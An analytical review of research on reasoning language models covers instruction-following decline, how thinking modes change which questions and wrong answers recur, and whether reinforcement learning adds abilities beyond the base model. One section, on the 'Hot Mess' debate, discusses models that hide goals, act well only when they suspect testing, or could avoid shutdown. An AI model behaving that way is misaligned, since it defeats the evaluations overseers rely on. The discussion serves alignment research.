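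These comparisons hold the base model fixed, but they don't show that learning to reason caused the decline. The training data was all mathematics, and training on any material that narrow might make a model worse at following other instructions. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning in the expected format brought compliance back to 14.5%, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably cause the decline.

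In another experiment, Fu and colleagues continued to train a small reasoning model on the same problems each time but varied the maximum response length. Compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1% with a limit of 1,000 tokens, but fell to 14.3% with a limit of 8,000. Accuracy on mathematics was 11 points higher with the longer limit. This suggests that response length itself is part of the reason compliance falls.

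One possible reason is that a long trace puts the rule far from the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the rule at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Li and colleagues report a related effect inside the models, whose answers drew less on the words of the rule after step-by-step reasoning. Many of these failures may therefore be easy to reduce, which would support the artefact view.

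### The IndustryCode error table

Pass/fail results can't show whether a model that fails twice failed for the same reason both times. *IndustryCode* tries to show this for ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, using six error categories. The table lists all six, including the two mentioned earlier.

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Context confusion | 1.9% | 29.2% |
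| Misread problem | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% |
| Cut-off answer | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Sum | 43.0% | 84.1% |

The paper doesn't state what the percentages are shares of, who assigned the categories or how many cases they examined. The first omission matters most. The percentages aren't shares of the model's failures, unless a large group of failures is missing, because neither column adds up to 100%. They also don't seem to be shares of all answers, the reading considered earlier. The overall scores imply that the model failed about 76% of the subproblems with thinking off and 72% with it on, and about 93% and 95% of the full problems. Neither pair matches the table's 43% and 84%. The table may describe an unstated subset, in which case we can't tell how typical that subset is. The paper also calls the two versions of Doubao both "modes" and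 "variants", so they may not share the same weights.

The published examples give mixed support to the categories. The example of context confusion is convincing because, with thinking on, the model copied a paragraph of background from the prompt into a C++ program without marking it as a comment, so the program would not compile. According to the paper, the model misread another problem by storing an image's height as an unsigned number, although the file format allows negative heights. This example is unconvincing because the code printed beside the explanation correctly uses a signed number.

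Disagreements over why a model failed are common in this kind of work. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared two procedures for identifying the cause and found low agreement, even though both received the same question, reference answer and response. Some disagreements came from faulty questions. In one case, the Bengali translation left out a detail from the English, and a rater blamed the model although it had read the Bengali correctly.

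If both columns came from the same procedure applied to comparable cases, the jump from 1.9% to 29.2% is too large to dismiss as ordinary disagreement between raters. The paper doesn't establish that they did, so the table is a reason to look for this exchange in other programming tests, but it doesn't measure the exchange's size.

### Few new misses on harder problems

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the best question-by-question data come from Althoubi, who sampled eight answers to each question with thinking on and eight with thinking off. This makes his results much less sensitive to noise than a single run. Across nine comparisons of thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the model missed a question at least twice in 845 cases with thinking off and 416 with thinking on. Thinking therefore removed more than half of the repeated failures, and 386 of the 416 failures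 with thinking on (93%) also occurred with thinking off.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Qwen3-8B with thinking off missed 79 of the 90 AIME competition problems at least twice, so almost any set of failures would overlap with these. The MATH-500 results are more informative, because Qwen3-8B repeatedly missed only 25 problems with thinking on, and 21 of them were among the 117 it repeatedly missed with thinking off. Chance would produce an overlap of about six. This result is close to the delay view's prediction that the reasoning mode fails on a smaller set of questions, most of which were already difficult for the same model.

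Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found a similar imbalance when Qwen3-4B chose the better of two responses. On difficult conversations, only the thinking mode was right in 22.5% of cases, only the non-thinking mode was right in 4.0%, and both were wrong in 17.3%. Thinking therefore fixed more than five errors for each one it added, and sampling noise could account for some of the added errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can follow what different people believe. It treats the fact that reasoning and non-reasoning models answer partly different questions correctly as a sign of complementary strengths, but sampling noise can produce the same pattern between two runs of a single model.

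Reasoning models also miss a few questions that non-reasoning models get right. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, examined 25 questions that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-32B got right and the thinking version got wrong. In 18 of them, the thinking version's reasoning was not obviously worse. It had often found a plausible route to the solution but stopped before giving a complete final answer. The two versions were trained separately and the sample is small, but the failure resembles the stray commas on IFEval and the leaked text in *IndustryCode*. In all three cases, the model went wrong in producing the answer, with no obvious error in working out the solution.

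The exchange view therefore has good support where success depends on the exact form of the answer. When the hard part is finding the solution, the delay view is much better at predicting which questions a reasoning model will miss, at least for Qwen3.

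## Whether wrong answers repeat or scatter

With thinking off, Qwen3 also misses most of the questions it misses with thinking on, but the two modes may differ in how often they repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi found more repetition with thinking on. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models' errors become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer. Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons and different measures.

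### More repetition with thinking on

Suppose a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular wrong answer *a*. The collision index is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. The denominator counts the ways to draw two wrong answers one after the other, and the numerator counts the draws that match. If the wrong answers are 41, 41, 41, 17 and 90, then *C* = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. Right answers play no part, and the index needs at least two wrong ones. It compares a model only with itself, so it doesn't cover errors that different models share.

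Althoubi used 1,171 questions from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain math problems with open answers. GPQA-Diamond has science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has questions on many subjects with ten options each. He tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, two Olmo 3 Think models, and two of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have no reasoning training. He sampled eight answers per question from each model in each mode, for a total of 74,944, half of them from Qwen3. The table gives the average collision index for Qwen3, first over every question that a mode missed at least twice, and then over only the questions that both modes missed at least twice.

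| Benchmark and model | Each mode's own misses: on | off | Shared misses: on | off | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 21 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 19 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 28 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 28 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 12 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.59 | 0.16 | – | – | 7 |
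| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 94 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 77 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 60 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 47 |

Thinking raised the index in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. But thinking also fixes the easier questions, so the average with thinking on comes from a smaller and harder set. If hard questions tend to have one tempting wrong answer, the average would rise even if thinking had no effect on the answers to any particular question. Comparing only the questions missed both with and without thinking is therefore a better test. On these shared misses, the index still rose in all nine remaining comparisons, with a median increase of 0.124. (Althoubi dropped the tenth because only seven questions qualified.) The choice of questions did affect the result in some comparisons,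 and accounted for about half of the original gap for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro.

Individual comparisons are uncertain because few questions qualify. On shared misses, only three of the nine 95% intervals in Althoubi's table exclude zero, although he counts four in the text. The evidence is therefore that all nine results point the same way. This would happen by chance about once in 512 times if the results were independent, but they are not, because both model sizes answered the same questions and the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the outputs of larger ones. Other model families also give some support. On MATH-500, all four reasoning configurations scored above 0.45 and all four non-reasoning ones scored below it, as Althoubi had predicted in writing.

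He also reports that Qwen3-8B produced 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with thinking on and 522 with it off. The lower count is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems, because the model gave about a third as many wrong answers with thinking on. We would expect fewer distinct answers even if each wrong answer were as likely to repeat as with it off.

### Why the errors repeat

Even with thinking off, the errors are far from random. Pairs of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers matched 65% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, where random picks from the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On MMLU-Pro, which has nine wrong options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random picks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would almost never match, yet 14% of pairs did. Both modes evidently favour particular wrong answers, as the delay view would predict.

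The further increase with thinking on is consistent with the exchange view, and Althoubi suggests that a trace commits a model to an answer before it writes that answer down. However, the index can also rise if thinking only removes errors. Suppose that with thinking off a model gives two right answers, answers 41 three times because it misreads the problem, and gives three other wrong answers, all different, because of arithmetic slips. The collision index is 6/30, or 0.2. If thinking corrects the slips but not the misreading, the model gives five right answers and still answers 41 three times. The index rises to 1, even though thinking has made no answer worse.

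Restricting the comparison to shared misses doesn't rule this out, because the effect happens within a single question. A better test would be whether the most common wrong answer makes up a larger share of all eight answers with thinking. If it does, thinking is making the model more likely to give that answer. Althoubi released the graded answer for every sample, so anyone could run this test.

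Faulty answer keys might contribute too. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably finds the true answer is marked wrong eight times for the same answer, while a weaker model gives a mixture of answers. The same happens if the grading program fails to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form. Both problems would affect the thinking mode more, because it is more accurate and because these false errors would make up a larger share of its few wrong answers.

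*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and ran each version five times. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers varied between runs. But the study's consistency measure counts every change of answer, including changes between right and wrong, which the collision index ignores. Akimitsu also set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the variation from a short answer but may leave more in a long trace, where a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it. The models also came from different makers, so Althoubi's comparison is better evidence about the effect of thinking.

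### Why majority voting still works

If wrong answers repeat more, taking the most common of several answers should help less. On average, though, voting closed at least as much of the gap to 100% accuracy for reasoning models as for non-reasoning models. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with thinking off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The second gain is smaller mainly because the model had less left to gain. Voting closed 32% of the gap with thinking off and 31% with it on. Averaged over all four reasoning and all four non-reasoning configurations, it closed 25% for both groups. On the other four benchmarks combined, it closed 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the non-reasoning models.

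The repetition does little harm to voting overall because it mostly matters when one, two or three of the eight answers are right. If five are right, the vote succeeds however the other three are distributed, and if none is right, it fails regardless. Thinking moves many questions out of the one-to-three range. Across the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the answers right averaged 36.9% with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. Repetition makes votes more likely to fail on the difficult questions that remain, but there are far fewer of them.

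There is little direct evidence that votes fail more often on these questions. On questions where only a minority of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, voting produced the right answer 6.7% of the time with thinking on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Few questions met this condition, and Althoubi presents the result as consistent with his explanation rather than as confirmation of it.

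Repeated errors also make agreement among the eight samples a slightly worse sign of correctness when thinking is on. In comparisons between a question Qwen3-8B answered correctly and one it got wrong, its samples agreed more on the first question 87% of the time with thinking off and about 80% with thinking on. These figures exclude MATH-500 and count ties as half. The larger model showed a similar drop.

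Weighting the votes by signs of confidence doesn't solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven such methods on every model and benchmark, 280 combinations in all, and none significantly beat a plain vote. A program that can recognise a right answer would do much better, because it would need only one right sample (pass@k measures how often there is at least one among k samples).

When tokens are limited, turning thinking on can be a better use of them than voting on several answers with thinking off. On MATH-500, a single answer from Qwen3-8B with thinking on took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. Voting on eight answers with thinking off took about 9,600 tokens in total and was right 89.4% of the time.

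### Error as bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues start from a different question. When an AI system does something its developers didn't intend, does it tend towards one particular wrong outcome, or does the outcome vary from run to run? They borrow a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

The simplest version for multiple-choice questions uses squared error. It represents each answer as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, and averages these lists over many samples. Bias² is the squared distance from this average to the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance from each answer to that same average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model never changes its answer to a question, and approaches 1 as bias becomes a negligible part of the error.

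The main multiple-choice results use a related cross-entropy version, and Hägele and colleagues report the same qualitative pattern with both. They took at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each. Their variance therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt, which Althoubi held fixed.

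The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, all with reasoning on. The main results therefore compare shorter with longer reasoning and can't show how reasoning differs from answering directly. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, repairs to real software from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as its willingness to be shut down.

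Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average reasoning length and found that error-incoherence rose with length on every kind of task. Harder questions also get longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both, but errors in the longer half were clearly less consistent. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they measured length in actions instead of tokens.

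This still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) points out that a long argument may be able to justify more of the options than a short one, whichever model writes it. A trace could also be long because the model was already going back and forth between two answers in that run, in which case the inconsistency would cause the length.

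The experiment with reasoning budgets is closer to a causal test because the researchers varied the amount of reasoning themselves. They used low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models and limits from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget allows more backtracking and correction. Runs that happen to be long have less consistent errors, but larger budgets, if anything, make errors slightly more consistent. There may be a limit to this effect. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues, who forced models to continue past their natural stopping point and found that answers became more varied and less accurate.

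Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Averaging reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size but did not change bias. Majority voting also leaves bias in place, because more samples cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

### Both results on one question

Thinking can make wrong answers repeat more and still raise error-incoherence. Suppose a model answers one question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off. With thinking on, four answers are right and the other four are the same wrong answer. With thinking off, all eight are wrong, spread evenly over four different answers.

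| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 4, all the same | 8, two each of four answers |
| Collision index | 1 | 0.14 |
| Bias² | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average squared error | 1 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With thinking on, the average answer is 0.5 on the right option and 0.5 on one wrong option, so bias² is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it has a 1 where there should be a 0 and a 0 where there should be a 1. Half the answers are wrong, so the average squared error is 1, and the remaining 0.5 is variance. With thinking off, the average answer is 0 on the right option and 0.25 on each of the four wrong ones, so bias² is 1 + 4 × 0.25² = 1.25, out of an average squared error of 2.

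The wrong answers repeat far more with thinking on, yet error-incoherence is higher because it also counts the variation between right and wrong. For a single question on which the model picks one answer each time, the squared-error version works out as

error-incoherence = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 + *s*) / 2

where *r* is the share of answers that are right. To find *s*, take each wrong answer's share of all the wrong answers, square these shares and add them up. With many samples, *s* is practically the collision index. More right answers raise error-incoherence, while more repetition among the wrong ones lowers it. In the example, the first effect is larger.

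The formula also limits a model's score to 0.5 on a question it never gets right, however widely its answers scatter. A higher score means the model sometimes finds the right answer. So in this version of the measure, error that is mostly variance often comes from a model that can do the task, but not reliably.

Error-incoherence can even rise when neither the accuracy nor the repetition of wrong answers changes. Suppose one model always gets a first question right and always gives the same wrong answer to a second. Another model gets each question right half the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to that question. Both models have 50% accuracy and a collision index of 1, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The longer runs in Hägele and colleagues' experiments might behave like the second model, sometimes reaching the right answer and otherwise repeating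 one wrong answer. Their result is good evidence that errors become less consistent from run to run as reasoning lengthens, but it doesn't show that the wrong answers become more varied.

### From scattered errors to the risk of wrong goals

*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its name from a blog post by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which distinguished an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues no consistent goal, and described humans as a "hot mess" of the second kind. In a post about the paper's results, Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look "more like industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained them to pursue. They still worry about models that consistently pursue badly chosen goals their developers did train, and would give research on that problem more weight.

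The argument depends on two assumptions in addition to the measurements, and critics have attacked both. The first is that a system with a harmful goal would fail the same way each time, so its failures would show up as bias. The second is that the pattern of errors on tests with known answers carries over to more capable systems acting in the world.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that a ratio doesn't measure how much consistent misbehaviour there is. A very capable model with a tiny bias and a somewhat larger variance would score as highly incoherent, and RobertM sees no reason to find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any bad behaviour would be less consistent across copies of the model and over time.

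That reply is reasonable if bias is low on every task, but the measure adds up error over many tasks and can hide one where bias is high. Suppose a model faces 1,000 situations. In 999 of them, it acts correctly 90% of the time and otherwise makes widely scattered mistakes. In the last, it takes the same harmful action every time. Using squared error, error-incoherence is 0.95 for the 999 situations alone and 0.94 for all 1,000, so the consistent harmful action barely changes the result. People who worry about wrong goals often have this kind of rare situation in mind, such as one in which a model could avoid being shut down.

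RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away models that hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied in the comments on the post that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true only in tests where the model acts on its goal. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested adds neither bias nor variance, so the measurements can't distinguish it from a model with no hidden goal. I think this is the more serious of RobertM's two objections.

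The paper's clearest evidence about goals comes from an artificial task in which Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. RobertM objects that the smaller networks failed because they lacked ability, not because they aimed at something else. The training examples all pointed to the right target, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network would learn a wrong one. Sohl-Dickstein argues in defence that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones and are a better guide than thought experiments. Trends in overall error have held in this way, but it is less clear that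 trends in the split between bias and variance do.

A commenter on RobertM's post makes a better case for the inference. A very capable system with the wrong goal should usually choose the same effective action each time, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. Another commenter replies that the best action is sometimes random, as in poker, so a skilled system could vary its behaviour and still pursue one goal. Even the first commenter thinks a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right for the experiments so far.

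The variance may also have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) separates models that lose track of information given earlier, models that fail to look for information they need, and models whose values are wrong for the situation. The post predicts that the first is the main cause in long runs, and proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether behaviour improves. It reports no data, but Fu and colleagues ran a similar test with formatting rules, and repeating the rule at the end of the trace raised compliance. If lost information explains most of the scatter, better handling of long contexts could remove it without changing a model's goals.

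Some variation isn't a failure, because a consistent model can give different answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems, sampled each model 20 times per question, and had another model group the responses into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. Graham and colleagues also report that, on Hägele and colleagues' data, most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite of the trend Hägele and colleagues found.

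The models that did contradict themselves had been trained on narrow, mostly harmful material. For example, when asked who it was, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. The contradictions may come from narrow training and not from misalignment, because mixing harmless data into the training of two politically slanted models restored their consistency. If so, they don't support the hot mess theory, even though the misaligned models were the inconsistent ones. Adding written reasoning to the training data of three other models cut their effective number of positions by about 15–28%. If reasoning also makes more capable misaligned models more consistent, the scatter in today's failures would be a poor guide to how those models would fail.

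## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning could make a model more accurate by teaching it to solve problems its base model could not, or only by increasing how often it uses kinds of solutions that its base model already produced occasionally. In the second case, the reasoning model should still fail every problem that its base model never solves, as the delay view predicts. Experiments on small open models mostly support this prediction when reinforcement learning is the only additional training. They also show that a trained model can fail problems its base model could solve, and that a model can gain abilities by training on another model's traces.

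### At least one success in *k* tries

To find out what a model can reach, researchers sample many answers to each problem and check whether any is right. Their usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04, so its pass@64 is about 0.96. If training raises the success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises by 75 points but pass@64 by only about 4. A gain that is large at *k* = 1 and disappears at large *k* suggests that training made existing solutions more likely.

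Since nobody knows *p*, researchers draw *n* answers (at least *k*), count the *c* correct ones, and compute

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 8, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Putting 2/8 into the first formula would give 0.68, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

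A base model can even overtake its trained version as *k* grows. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained version solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. The trained version's average score would be higher at pass@1 (40% versus 5%) but lower at pass@64 (50% versus 96%).

### The 2025 claim

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led at small *k*, but their base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

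The trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models had not solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a subset of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

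Their tables show a less uniform decline than that conclusion suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH500 all six models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4–97.4%, against 96.2%). On held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a harder competition set, three were slightly ahead and three behind. Pass@256 fell clearly only with longer training.

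Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), when they trained two newer base models and tested them on 120 AIME problems. The first two rows of the table come from Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH test and the last two from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | pass@1, base | pass@1, trained | pass@256, base | pass@256, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 150 steps | 10.2% | 25.1% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
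| Qwen2.5-7B, 450 steps | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.3% | 19.8% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8% | 28.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

In every row, training adds at least 8 points to pass@1 and nothing to pass@256. By contrast, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), report that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. The 94.5% does show that the base model could solve most of the problems within 256 attempts, but researchers on the other side of the dispute count a rise at *k* = 256 as a new ability.

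### How much of pass@k is luck

Given enough tries, a model can get the right answer by guessing. On a question with four options, random choice has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 0.99, so pass@k at large *k* is almost useless for multiple-choice tests. Guessing can also work on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem, and that many uniformly random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model with more varied answers has more chances to guess right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 tries before training and 8.0 after it.

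Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the traces behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the crossover also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores without explaining the whole pattern.

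A stricter measure would count a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right, and then use the same estimator. If a base model gives the right answer 5% of the time but reasons soundly in only a fifth of those cases, its pass@64 falls from 0.96 to 0.47. Wen and colleagues, whom several of the newer papers cite, find that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning when the measure takes the reasoning into account. This measure is hard to apply because someone has to judge thousands of traces. An automatic judge that occasionally accepts a flawed solution brings back the same problem, because the chance that it accepts at least one also grows with *k*.

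### Problems that training fixes and problems that it loses

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 grade-school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed before reinforcement learning but solved after it, using greedy decoding both times. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

This result is weaker than it sounds because a single sample from the base model was already right 23.5% of the time on these problems, so at least one of 64 tries was almost certain to succeed on most of them. The experiment shows that a greedy answer can change from wrong to right without the model gaining a new ability, but it provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

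Some of the apparent improvement came from formatting answers correctly, not from better mathematics. In a short training run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the grader required the answer inside the expected markers, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when it accepted the answer anywhere. A longer run raised accuracy under the looser rule from 30.0% to 40.8%, so sustained training did improve the mathematics. A few worked examples in the prompt could replace part of the training. With them, the untrained model scored 74.8% on the word problems, close to the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples closed only about a third of the gap between the two models.

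After reinforcement learning, a model can fail on problems that the base model solved. These losses are easy to miss because pass@1 rises at the same time, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems were lost. The paper also tests a training method that protects rarely solved problems, using one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the method's advantage in these tests came from not losing those problems.

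In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that such losses can hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They reason that a model which solves a problem once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of practically 1 on it. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it further concentrates the model on the solutions it already favours. Most updates come from problems like this, so pass@256 can fall overall even if the model is learning to solve some new problems.

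Early in training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times were solved, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes would happen without any training. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 tries. Comparing two sets of 256 tries from the base model would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

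Chen and colleagues also updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and the model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is stronger evidence that the usual decline can be avoided than that the model gained a new ability. With no right answers to reinforce, the updates can only make wrong answers less likely, which makes rarer answers more likely, including right ones that the base model could already produce.

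Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest why some studies find that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities and others find that it shrinks them. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Training on common digits reduced pass@k, while training on rare digits raised it at first but lowered it after prolonged training, as the network forgot the common ones. The researchers propose that language models behave similarly. Where the base model is weak, it has little to forget, so gains raise the overall score, but in familiar areas such as mathematics, forgetting can mask them. A digit classifier is much simpler than a model that writes proofs, but this account fits the conflicting results better than a rule that reinforcement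 learning always narrows or always expands abilities.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues tested what training adds by combining Qwen3-4B with its trained version. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the combined system used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone.

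Simpler interventions did much worse. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, brought accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. A sampling method that makes a model's already likely responses even likelier gave no consistent gain on AIME. This counts against the simplest form of the idea that training only selects, because the system needed particular choices that the base model would not usually have made.

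Also, the combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 tokens per response from the trained model, which is easily enough to express a skill that the base model lacks. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether training creates new lines of reasoning, but the results do show that training's benefits need not come with a loss of variety. The combined system's pass@256 was 67.5%, about 6 points above both models, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7).

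Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, borrowed even less from the reasoning model. They sorted the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they found a vector that makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the answer. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add.

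Steering recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy between base and reasoning model for four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and 11% for four models trained on another model's traces. The fairest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, because three reasoning models share it as a base. All three score 96–98% on MATH500, against about 61% for the base. Steering recovered 60% of the gap for the model trained only by reinforcement learning, 15% for the one trained on traces, and 14% for the one trained with both methods.

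Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while training on traces teaches it new ones. The first claim fits easier problems best. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered 94% of the gap on grade-school word problems but only 49% on a harder set. The method also needs the reasoning model both to fit the vectors and to choose among them. The second claim is less certain because, as Venhoff and colleagues point out, low recovery could mean that the method failed to find the right vectors.

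### What a teacher adds

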